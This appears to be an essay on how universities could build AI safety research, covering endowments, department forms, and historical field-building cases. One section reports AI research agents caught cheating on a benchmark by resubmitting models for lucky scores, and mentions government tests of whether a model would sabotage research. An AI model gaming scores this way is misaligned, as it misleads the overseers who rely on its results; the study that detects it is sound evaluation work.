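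Nobody can be very confident in either date, so a sensible plan should do some good under both. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later. University investments differ greatly in how well they meet this standard. In the table, the dates for released teaching time and for students' first papers are rough assumptions.

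| Investment begun in January 2027 | First benefit | If AI does most research by 2030 | If that takes until 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for existing professors' time | 2027 | Useful at once | Useful, but ends with the money |
| A junior professor who starts in September 2027 | Research within a year, tenure around 2033 | About two years of research, without tenure's protection | Many years of protected work |
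| Doctoral students in existing departments | Papers from about 2029, doctorates around 2033 | A few early papers | The main supply of future professors |
| An endowed chair | One year's return at a time | Most of the money still unspent | A lasting post |
| A new doctoral degree | Graduates from 2034 to 2036 | Too late | Valuable if the methods have settled |

The conflict is clearest with an endowed chair. A $5 million endowment that pays out 4% a year would provide only $600,000 in three years. The same $5 million could fund 25 researchers for one year at $200,000 each. Someone who expects AI to transform research by 2030 should prefer the researchers, while someone who trusts the panel's median has good reason to prefer the chair.

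New degrees are the hardest to justify now. If advanced AI arrives soon, they will come too late to help, and if it doesn't, universities can wait until researchers agree on what to teach. Erlangen, for example, started late on fullerenes and suffered no lasting harm. Professorships are harder to postpone because a post, once filled, may not open again for thirty years. If computer science departments fill their new AI posts with people who have no interest in safety, a safety degree approved in 2035 will have few professors to teach it.

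### If AI systems do much of the research

These calculations assume that people will keep doing most AI safety research, which may not be true even before AGI. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the faulty model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score for the result. The agents shared their results and could build on each other's methods.

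The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that rose from 40% to 70% on a test would therefore close half the gap. The researchers combined scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, so a method that gained nothing on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one test hidden from the agents. The top method for each of the ten faults also improved scores on the hidden test.

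For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents did better than the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved safety and preserved general ability. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

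The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Giving people the same chance to revise would probably narrow the gap in quality, but not the gap in cost. An agent costs about $4 an hour in AI fees, while a researcher costs $150 an hour.

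In a further test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Opus 4.8 that had already had some safety training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released. The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and excluded those attempts.

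All of this depended on having a test to improve against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) examined judging the quality of research proposals, a task that has no such test. A model wrote AI safety proposals, and four experienced researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher had a strong and clear preference. A second researcher would agree with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

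With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even 60% might be luck. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol performed near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Human judgement does not look very reliable either, since researchers agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering. The benchmark also cannot show which proposals would have worked, because it measures agreement with experts' opinions.

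*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing that. It compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models, based on literature ending in 2025, with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The proposals often resembled the published papers in task and method but rarely contained the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI ones furthest below the human ones on expected chance of success. Researchers' choices are an imperfect standard, but the AI ideas that matched no human paper received the worst ratings, so the models do not seem to have found good directions that people missed.

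Agents may be doing alignment research before a new doctoral student graduates, which could be a reason for universities to stop preparing to train alignment researchers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the main reason for caution. It argues that alignment research includes many tasks without a clear standard of success, and that many of these are hard for people to supervise. Automated research could therefore contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, leading a developer to believe that an unsafe new system is safe, even if no agent tried to sabotage anything. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to research of this kind.

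Cheap agents would probably change what universities should pay for more than whether they should take part in AI safety research. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour cost $960, plus the cost of training and testing the models. A university group could afford that, although it would be renting the agents from a frontier company. Students who only learn to tune training methods may find that agents do it better by the time they graduate. People who can design a test, notice that a promising result is wrong and publish that conclusion when a company would prefer they didn't are of more lasting value. It is unclear whether a doctorate teaches this well, because experienced researchers often disagreed with one another.

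### Nonprofits, government institutes and fellowships

Other organisations can do some of this work sooner. A nonprofit laboratory can hire someone within weeks and drop a method that stops working, without asking an academic committee. Nonprofits and smaller firms already employ more than half the people on the 2025 list. They cannot usually award doctorates or promise jobs for life, and many rely on a few donors. Under Legg's forecast, there is a good argument that the next five years matter most and that permanence is therefore worth little. Under the panel's forecast, a laboratory founded now would have to win new grants for more than twenty years.

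Government institutes can get access that most professors lack. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 before Anthropic released it, to see whether the model might sabotage research inside an AI company. But this was a collaboration, which a company can end. Ministers can change an institute's priorities or close it, and its staff may not be free to criticise government policy. Unlike a university, though, a government could pass a law requiring companies to give its institute access.

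Fellowships bring in new people fastest. MATS, one of the largest in AI safety, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each group, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. For its summer 2026 group, about 600 applicants for experimental research alone reached the third stage of selection. Fellowships can also produce serious research. The lead researchers on both the automated research study and *TASTE* were in Anthropic's fellowship programme. But fellows need another job when the placement ends, and their mentors work for other employers. If most of those employers are frontier companies, the companies will also strongly influence what newcomers learn to consider important.

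A shared arrangement could make up for some of these weaknesses. A professor who spent a year at a government institute could study a model before its release, then return to a post that neither the minister nor the company controls. The university would first have to create that post, and an established department would have to accept that AI safety deserves one.

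## Winning acceptance from established departments

Most of the people who decide whether AI safety gets a professorship work on other subjects. Professors in the host department usually vote on whom to hire, committees of professors approve new courses and degrees, and established researchers referee the papers a candidate needs for promotion. If two of a computer science department's 30 professors work on AI safety, a candidate who needs a simple majority has to win over at least 14 of the other 28.

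Professors can also hold up a plan that their university's leaders want. When UCLA proposed ending state funding for its business school's MBA programme, a committee of the University of California's faculty senate suspended its review of the plan, and UCLA could only say that it would keep seeking approval (Byrne, 2012, *Faculty Halt UCLA B-School Independence*). A donor who offers to fund an AI safety chair has no vote on such a committee either.

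### Two fields that antagonised their neighbours

Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, finds that cryonics and molecular nanotechnology both grew unusually slowly and that their advocates behaved in similar ways. Cryonics is the low-temperature preservation of people whom medicine can no longer keep alive, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to make almost anything with tiny machines called assemblers, and is close to the atomically precise manufacturing in Snodin and Kinniment's comparison.

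Advocates of nanotechnology and cryonics wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work. They got plenty of press coverage, which annoyed scientists in the neighboring fields. For nanotechnology these were chemists, and for cryonics they were cryobiologists, who study living tissue at low temperatures. Many of these scientists felt that ideas with no compelling evidence were getting more attention than their own research. Some also suspected, wrongly, that the attention had brought in a lot of money. The advocates made things worse by speaking dismissively of the two fields most likely to supply them with recruits and grants.

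The established scientists responded with boundary work, the sociologists' term for efforts to keep people out of a profession. According to a history by the cryonicist Mike Darwin, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, changed the bylaws of their professional societies to bar cryonicists from joining, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Darwin was on one side of this quarrel, and Muehlhauser warns that the account may be biased.

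*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced a debate in the chemists' main newsweekly between Eric Drexler, who created the field of nanotechnology, and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. In the view of The New Atlantis (2004), the two talked past each other, and Smalley ended by abandoning scientific reasoning and accusing Drexler of having "scared our children". When the United States put its national nanotechnology programme into law in 2003, it largely left Drexler out. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler chaired, quotes a comment on the bill that the "legitimate scientific community" had no interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

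Muehlhauser, like Snodin, cannot tell how much of the harm came from the quarrels and how much from doubt over whether either technology would work. The New Atlantis is more favorable to Drexler and argues that no critic had made a scientific case against the detailed version of the idea that held up.

AI safety has some of the same history. Transformer reports that many of today's prominent researchers say they joined the field because of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, which include a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. The important difference is that AI safety researchers can now run experiments on existing models. A sceptical professor doesn't have to accept any forecast about superintelligence to check whether a model deceived its user.

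### How law and economics got into elite law schools

Law and economics studies legal rules through the incentives they create, such as whether making factories pay for pollution leads them to pollute less. In the 1960s, few American legal scholars thought economics relevant to their work outside specialities like antitrust. According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2014), by then every American law degree included some law and economics in its required courses, and the elite schools had many professors, programmes and centres devoted to it.

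The standard history is *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) by the political scientist Steven Teles. Muehlhauser summarises it and calls it perhaps the most impressive of more than 50 histories consulted for the case studies. The movement began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, and its members were often blunt with scholars in neighbouring fields. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled that Richard Posner would study family law for six weeks and then publish articles saying that everything in the field was wrong. The family lawyers would reply that they had been only 80% wrong. Baird claimed to have won tenure by telling bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

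Rudeness therefore cannot be the whole reason that cryonics and nanotechnology stayed outside established departments. A family lawyer who disliked Posner could still read the article and find parts of it right and useful, but chemists had no similar way to find out that they had underestimated assemblers.

Henry Manne, the movement's main organiser, also ran seminars lasting several weeks that taught economics to law professors, and similar ones for judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended. Teles argues that people came for the intellectual stimulation and that the professional networks they formed were a by-product. Manne also raised money for economics students to take law degrees. Of the 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts, mostly in law schools, where they could vote on later appointments. The German physiologists Habinek studied gained acceptance in much the same way.

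Most of the money came from the John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative funder that began paying for programmes at elite law schools in the early 1980s. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System*, the foundation planned to start with the top schools, assuming that less prominent ones would feel they had to follow. Chicago, Yale and Harvard got programmes early, and eight more universities, including Stanford, Columbia and Toronto, got them between 1986 and 1989. Spending was modest at first, with Olin and other conservative foundations putting at least $4.45 million into the field between 1985 and 1989, or a little over $9 million in 2017 dollars. Olin eventually gave law schools about $50 million, plus $20 million for individual research and special programmes, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Law and Economics to Campus*.

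At Harvard, the Olin Foundation funded a subject that professors had already accepted. In 1986, Burlingame reported in *New Program Ties Ec and Law* that a $900,000 Olin grant would pay for law and economics courses, research, visiting lecturers and student fellowships, and that the law school had already offered courses in the subject for years. Stanford's programme gave existing faculty a reason to welcome it by funding their research. It had awarded 369 research grants to professors and students by the time of Olin's last gift, which brought the foundation's total to $8.2 million, according to Stanford Law School's *Law and Economics Program Receives $3 Million Gift*.

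Some of the spending achieved little. A former Olin Fellow at Yale recalls in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Influence of the Olin Programs in Law and Economics at Yale* that the law school gave financial aid only according to need. Olin's money therefore replaced aid the fellows would have received anyway, and they got little else except an invitation to an annual reception. In 2000, the foundation was pleased to count 61 former fellows among America's law professors. Teles suspects that some of them would have succeeded without the fellowship, and the former fellow calls this an understatement. The fellowships may still have helped by persuading sceptical professors to tolerate the rest of the programme.

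Other conservative legal projects did worse. The movement's early public-interest law firms each covered a region and relied on local businessmen, who tended to abandon their free-market principles whenever government help suited their companies. In a 1980 report for Scaife, another conservative foundation, Michael Horowitz urged the movement to depend less on business and to compete in universities. Many funders changed their strategy as a result.

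Manne also tried to build up a sympathetic law school rather than win over an established one. In blog posts on Teles's book, Farrell and Kimberly (2009) contrast the programmes Olin spread across many law schools with George Mason University's law school, which Manne built up as an explicitly libertarian institution. Both approaches helped the field last despite opposition from law professors. But Manne's approach requires a university willing to hand over control of a school, and AI safety has no obvious candidate.

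Acceptance also changed law and economics. Olin had very little control over how elite schools used its money, and the field came to have more moderate liberals and more mathematics than the foundation wanted. Donors to AI safety should expect something similar. A professor hired to study loss of control may, ten years later, be working on whatever topics are then in favor at machine learning conferences.

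Law and economics had advantages that AI safety cannot copy. Baird recalled that the field was open and good work was easy, and the movement's free-market leanings appealed to wealthy funders. Teles warns readers not to imitate the movement's organisations, because they suited the weaknesses of conservatives in law at the time. AI safety can learn more from how the movement offered established professors training, research money and publishable ideas before it needed their votes.

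### What academics think of AI safety

AI safety's reputation has improved a great deal, although the evidence is mostly anecdotal. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and says they have plenty of interested students.

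Students do not vote on appointments, however, and some of the professors who do are irritated. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (working out what a model's internal parts do) ignore the established conferences and so reinvent existing methods. Failing to read these researchers' papers can insult them, even though hardly anyone in AI safety would intend to. The demand for supervisors has also drawn some of them in. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in 2024 that students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and "there is free pizza".

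Krueger has asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish at the usual venues. They tended to say that they already work with everyone they want to talk to, that they don't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they are too busy. Many post their work on LessWrong, a forum where discussion is fast and often detailed. But a professor who looks there to judge the field's quality will also find posts on transhumanism and confident claims with little support. Krueger thinks this leads some established academics to dismiss the whole community.

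*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) gives a more systematic account of this insularity. It argues that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly for what we should do now) have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The community maintains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions, the paper argues. A student might join a reading group, take career advice from the same community, get a job at an AI company and then read research on the community's forums, without having to persuade an outsider.

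This matters to hiring committees because they usually rely on letters from experts with no stake in the candidate. If the candidate's referees, funders and co-authors all belong to one community, five enthusiastic letters may carry little more information than one. The study does not show that the community's conclusions are wrong, though. Law and economics also had a small circle of founders and one dominant donor, but law professors still judged its articles on their merits.

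Some critics think the closeness has affected the research. Transformer quotes a paper that compares studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with research from about 50 years ago that tried to teach apes language. The paper warns that researchers who already expect rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, and that many of the relevant papers come from a small, overlapping group of authors. The critics take the risk seriously and want stronger evidence for it.

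### Stricter norms and problems for outsiders

AI safety could adopt standards of evidence that outsiders can check. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the ordinary standards of AI research do not suit AI safety. A mainstream paper usually shows that a system can do something and reports its average performance, whereas a safety paper often has to show that a system will not do something, even when a user tries to make it. In safety research, one rare failure may matter more than many successes.

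Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, including publishing plans and data, reporting failed experiments, matching the strength of a claim to the evidence, and having another team try to break the result. The requirements are stricter when the stakes are higher. An exploratory idea needs only a clear label as conjecture, a note of its uncertainties and a statement of conflicts of interest, while a claim that a company will use to justify releasing a model must meet all eight principles. Researchers can withhold dangerous details if a committee with at least one outside expert approves and its members sign a public record.

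Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five research practices. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, and four reported worst-case or adversarial tests. Only one met the standard for sharing its materials, and one met the standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent check of its central claim, though with so few papers, the true share with such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie argues for independent verification but was the only person to code the papers. A larger study with a second coder is under way.

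The code could help AI safety gain respect as strategic management did, by meeting standards that neighbouring fields recognise. But it requires more of researchers than most machine learning departments do. A doctoral student who claims that a method reduces deception would need another team to replicate or attack the result, and few laboratories have money set aside for checking outside theses. If only AI safety researchers follow the code, they may publish less than the colleagues they compete with for jobs. The code could make them easier to hire only if departments gave credit for replications.

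AI safety researchers can also offer established departments problems that suit their skills. Levine (2026) wrote *Math for AI Safety* for working mathematicians and arranged it by their specialities, such as logic, probability, algebra and geometry. Each part ends with at least one open problem that needs no experience in AI safety. For example, logicians have proved that two programs able to read each other's code can cooperate where ordinary game theory predicts betrayal. Levine asks how long the proofs needed for this cooperation have to be, a question that could interest a logician who has no opinion about AI risk.

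Levine also warns mathematicians that their discipline has weakened itself by treating areas such as cryptography and mathematical statistics as other people's subjects, and that it could repeat the mistake with AI safety. This argument is more likely to persuade a mathematics department than an appeal to existential risk, because it concerns the department's own future. The paper dates only from September 2026, so it is too early to know whether many mathematicians will respond.

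### How broadly to define the field

Whether a logician or a privacy researcher can fill an AI safety post depends on what the department thinks the field includes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and whom governments treat as experts, and that these effects grow once journals, funders and departments adopt those boundaries.

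One argument for defining AI safety broadly, to cover every kind of harm from AI, is that this definition best explains what the field's central projects have in common. Most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on present models, and the same causes often produce both ordinary and catastrophic harms. For example, a language model can write hate speech and explain how to build a bomb because its training data contained both. If only catastrophic risks from future systems counted, two papers could report the same experiment and only the one that mentioned future systems would be AI safety. Treating the field as a branch of engineering would instead exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power.

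Harding and Kirk-Giannini also make a practical argument that a field that considers every kind of harm can put its effort wherever it will prevent the most. They want research on bias and research on catastrophes to appear at the same conferences, and they want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. One objection is that catastrophic risks would then get less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on these risks would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it had the most merit.

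This reply is less convincing for universities than for the field in general. It assumes that someone will fairly compare the merits of very different projects, but academic careers favour work that a standard test can score. Under a broad definition of AI safety, a candidate with a new argument about controlling superhuman systems could keep losing to candidates who study bias, even if the argument mattered more.

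In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) support the broad view with a systematic review. They searched two large databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", found 2,666, and added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then removed papers that were off topic, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

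Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers they reviewed into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or corrupted images. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems, and included the papers that discuss existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety continues the older tradition of making technology safe. They argue that presenting it mainly as a response to existential risk drives away researchers with other motives, misleads the public and leads people who doubt that risk to resist safety measures. They expect that a broader field would attract more funding.

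The review is good evidence that journals and conferences already accept a large body of work that a department could call AI safety. It is weaker evidence about what self-described AI safety researchers do. A search for "robust" was bound to find many papers on noisy data, and the review left out the forums and most of the preprints where work on catastrophic risk tends to appear. The search also ended in November 2023, before much of the recent research on language models.

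A broad department would have to bring AI safety researchers together with AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harms such as discrimination. The two groups seldom work with each other. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9% both.

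They then linked co-authors in a network of the 4,564 people with at least two of these papers. Overall, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were within five steps of each other in the network, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random.

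The split between safety and ethics is real but less complete than the headline figure suggests. About 51% of the people in the network had used both vocabularies, in the same paper or in different ones. The overall figure is higher than the figure for either group, so it probably leaves out most links involving these people. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of researchers lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the two groups. But the share was still 52.9% when the group labels were random, so most of this concentration has little to do with safety and ethics.

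Ethics researchers and engineers have reasons to vote against each other's candidates. Many ethics researchers think that work on speculative catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Some engineers think that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a system. Roytburg and Miller recommend tests that cover both current harms and possible catastrophes, and joint conference sessions with referees from both groups. A department could start by hiring people who already publish on both, since each group is likely to know their work.

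A broad definition of AI safety gives a department many more qualified candidates, and referees it already trusts. It also opens up funding from public agencies and charities that care about medical errors or discrimination and have no view on superintelligence. But it also means a university can claim to have an AI safety group simply by relabelling professors who work on noisy data. Donors who gave money to prevent a catastrophe would then have good reason to feel cheated.

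A narrow definition protects the post's subject and shows colleagues why existing appointments don't already cover it. But few candidates who fit the definition have the usual publications, and most of their referees come from the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe. The money would come mainly from the few donors who share that community's forecasts, and a department that doubts them would have little reason to keep the post after the money ran out.

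A university could define AI safety broadly for a programme and narrowly for individual posts. It might advertise a post for research on controlling AI systems more capable than their overseers, and invite applications from cryptographers, statisticians and safety engineers. The hiring committee could then judge each candidate's ability by the standards of a discipline it knows, and the advertised topic would ensure that the person hired worked on the problem.

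## Choosing between a centre, shared posts and a new department

In late 2024, the State University of New York (SUNY) asked its doctoral universities to propose an institute, a centre or a department in AI and society. A report by the University at Buffalo (2024) gives the same funding limit for all three, $2 million a year for three years, and Buffalo proposed a department.

The form makes little difference during those three years. It matters later, when the grant ends or a new dean wants the offices back. An AI safety group can be a research centre, a set of posts shared with an existing department, a department of its own, or a whole school with its own dean. Rules vary between universities, but the usual arrangements are these:

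| Form | Who appoints professors | Who decides on degrees | Main cost | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research centre | The professors' home departments | The home departments | Staff, space and projects, mostly on soft money | Grants or contracts run out and nobody renews them |
| Shared posts | An existing department, often after consulting the partner unit | The existing department | Part or all of each salary | A professor leaves and the department hires in another subject |
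| New department | Its own professors, with the dean's approval | Its own professors, with outside approval | About a dozen permanent salaries | University leaders close or merge it, usually after a faculty review |
| New school | Its own departments and dean | Its own departments | Several departments and a dean's office | The governing board closes or merges it |

Limits like those the University of California sets for its centres are common. *Are Universities Biased Against the Liberal Arts?* (Osley-Thomas, 2015) cites a survey of 761 directors of research centres at about 70 American universities with medical schools. Most of the centres did not control faculty appointments and paid little towards faculty salaries, and 85% granted no degrees.

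A shared post puts one professor in two units. One of them, usually the older department, is the tenure home, which votes on promotion and has to keep the professor if the other unit closes. The post is then as safe as any other in that department. The drawbacks fall mainly on the professor, who has two sets of meetings to attend and whose tenure may be decided by colleagues who can judge only half the work. AI safety could also lose the post when the professor leaves, unless the two units have agreed in writing that the successor will work on it.

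A new department needs much more consent. At Buffalo, 83% of the faculty in the two colleges involved approved the plan, and the Faculty Senate passed it by 53 votes to 6, with 2 abstentions (Wuetcher, 2025, *UB Council gets update on AI and society department*). Existing professors could move fully to the department, take a joint appointment or become affiliates, so nobody had to give up a secure post to take part.

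Other departments also stood to gain from the new department. It teaches the core AI courses for a set of new undergraduate degrees, and they supply the rest. For example, political science proposed a degree in AI and policy analysis, and philosophy proposed one in AI, logic and ontology. SUNY had approved all seven proposals by June 2025, but they still needed approval from the state education department.

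A school would give AI safety the most control. Its dean would negotiate a budget directly with the university's leaders, and lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists could all hold their main posts there. But a school with three departments of twelve professors each would have 36 posts to fill. The 2025 list of AI safety organisations gives a total of only about 185 people working on the subject in universities worldwide, many of them too junior for a professorship. The school would have to hire many of its professors from other universities, which would do little for the field as a whole.

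### What a permanent post costs

A $5 million endowment that pays out 4.5% a year provides $225,000 annually. To keep its value, the endowment has to earn 4.5% plus inflation, or about 7% if inflation is 2.5%.

Whether $225,000 pays for a professor depends on seniority. Take $200,000 as the salary of a senior computer science professor and $130,000 as that of a new assistant professor. Both are rough assumptions for a large American research university, and some departments pay far more. If pensions, health insurance and other benefits add 30%, the senior professor costs $260,000 a year and the junior one $169,000. The endowment each post needs is its yearly cost divided by the payout rate:

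- senior post: $260,000 ÷ 0.045 = about $5.8 million
- junior post: $169,000 ÷ 0.045 = about $3.8 million

Endowing twelve posts at $5 million each would take $60 million, which would pay out $2.7 million a year. A department that opened with four senior and eight junior professors would spend about $2.4 million a year on their salaries and benefits, leaving $300,000 for everything else, including administrators, doctoral students and computing. Once all twelve were senior, they would cost $3.1 million a year, about $400,000 more than the endowment paid out. The gap would widen if academic salaries rose faster than inflation.

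Few departments start with $60 million, and most rely on the university's core budget. Buffalo expects to hire ten professors with its $5 million from the state. Even if it spent nothing on computing, that would be $500,000 each, enough to employ a junior professor for about three years. Wuetcher reports that the provost's office will add recurring funds. This makes the department look more secure than the state grant alone would suggest, but how much more depends on the amount, which Wuetcher doesn't give. Stony Brook, another SUNY university, received $5 million over three years for a similar department, with the possibility of renewal, according to its *SUNY invests $5M in new Department of Tech, AI and Society* (2025).

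A permanent salary doesn't pay for research. In an advertisement for a department chair on Academic Jobs, Buffalo offers a tenured full professorship but expects tenured faculty to win outside funding for their research.

Buildings can cost far more than people. The Spectrum, Buffalo's student newspaper, reports that $196 million in SUNY funding will go towards a building for the new department, with construction expected to start in summer 2027. Invested at the same 4.5%, that sum would pay for 39 posts at $225,000. Universities can't usually move construction money into salaries, so Buffalo probably never had that choice. But the headline cost of a new department is a poor guide to how many people it will employ.

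### How the Whitaker Foundation built departments

Biomedical engineering is the best-known case of a private funder trying to create university departments. In the 1960s and 1970s, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) regularly rejected proposals that involved a lot of engineering, which it thought the National Science Foundation (NSF) should fund. The NSF thought that engineering proposals with a large medical part belonged at NIH. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, most universities also opposed combining engineering and medicine.

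The Whitaker Foundation began making grants in 1976 with money from the estate of Uncas Whitaker, an engineer and lawyer whose company made electrical connectors. Whitaker did not want the foundation to last for ever and become a bureaucracy. In 1991, its governing committee decided to spend everything and close in 2006 (Bloom, 2005, *A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell*). Spending rose to $70 million a year.

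By the time it closed, the foundation had awarded $805 million, over $710 million of it in biomedical engineering. It gave research grants to nearly 1,500 faculty members to help them establish careers in the field, and fellowships to more than 400 graduate students. It also paid for courses and helped universities build 13 buildings. During the foundation's last ten years, the number of biomedical engineering departments almost tripled, to about 75.

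The Whitaker research grants went mostly to people near the start of their careers. In the last round, 44 awards totalled just over $10 million (Anderson, *Whitaker F'dn awards to end*), an average of roughly $230,000. A $5 million endowment yields about that much in a year, though a dollar bought more then. Peter Ma, who used a Whitaker grant to study scaffolds for growing cartilage, told Bloom that the money was critical because Ma was not yet ready to compete for NIH funding. Another recipient, Darrell Irvine, thought NIH would have been extremely unlikely to fund work with so little data behind it. A small grant produced the first results, which the researcher then took to NIH.

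Boston University shows how the foundation's larger awards worked. Its biomedical engineering department dated from 1966. In *Biomedical engineering thrives on $14M Whitaker grant* (Craig, 2003), the department's chairman, Kenneth Lutchen, says it was among the first in the country. In 2001, the foundation gave the university $14 million to expand the existing department, and the university added $18 million of its own, about $1.29 for every dollar from the foundation.

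The $32 million paid for 12 new full-time professors, graduate fellowships, new courses, laboratories and part of a building. Boston University had filled eight of the 12 posts by late 2003. The new professors belonged to biomedical engineering and held secondary appointments in eight other departments, including physics, pharmacology and ophthalmology, according to BU Today's *A milestone for biomedical engineering*. The university therefore had both a department and shared posts. A pharmacologist who wanted an engineer's help had one as a colleague, and biomedical engineering still controlled the engineer's appointment.

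The money also came with what Lutchen called a catch, that the university had to finish everything within five years, and it did so in June 2006. If Boston had put the $32 million into an endowment and drawn 4.5% a year, it would have had $1.44 million a year, or $120,000 for each of the 12 professors, with nothing for laboratories. It spent the money instead, which paid for the laboratories as well, but it then had to find the salaries from other income.

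The foundation seems to have had most of its effect by helping to start departments whose permanent costs the universities then took on. If the whole $710 million had gone to the 50 or so departments added in its last decade, each would have received about $14 million. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is far less than it would take to endow twelve professorships today.

### Foundation money or federal money

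Universities had introduced biomedical engineering programmes in the 1950s, and Boston's department was already 35 years old when it won its award. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of charitable donors, therefore overstates the foundation's role when it writes that the foundation "essentially invented biomedical engineering" as a freestanding discipline.

There is stronger evidence that the foundation contributed to the later growth. By December 2003, its awards had enabled 38 universities to establish departments, according to Purdue University's *Purdue BME Receives Special $5M Award from Whitaker Foundation* (2003). If most of these were established in the decade when the total number of departments rose from about 25 to 75, the foundation helped to start around three-quarters of the new ones. Some of those universities might have started a department anyway.

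Federal funding was growing at the same time. The NIH budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, which *Biomechanics and neural control of movement, 20 years later* describes as timely for the biomedical engineering departments then multiplying across the United States. In December 2000, Congress and President Clinton created the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering within NIH. *Biomedical Engineering Professional Skills Development* credits the initial growth of the field's programmes to the Whitaker and Coulter foundations, which together invested over $1 billion, but notes that this growth coincided with rising federal investment.

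The two causes are hard to separate because some of the federal support may have resulted from the foundation's work. According to *BME 2.0*, the foundation's influence on the field likely eventually led to the new federal institute.

A larger NIH budget helps to explain why universities could afford to keep their departments of biomedical engineering, but it can't easily explain why they created them instead of hiring more biologists. A fair test would compare universities that won Whitaker awards with similar ones that applied and lost. Without that comparison, the most plausible reading is that the foundation determined what form the growth took and made it happen sooner, and federal grants then supported the new professors.

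This matters for AI safety because federal agencies in the United States have shown little interest in funding alignment research. Even if a donor copied the Whitaker Foundation's grants to young researchers and its matching awards, the people it supported might have no equivalent of the NIH to apply to in their fifth year.

### The closing of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

A well-funded centre can still fail. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with three years of funding, to study large questions about humanity's prospects. It hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, when the subject was still unknown at most universities. FHI was part of the Faculty of Philosophy and had about 40 staff at its peak.

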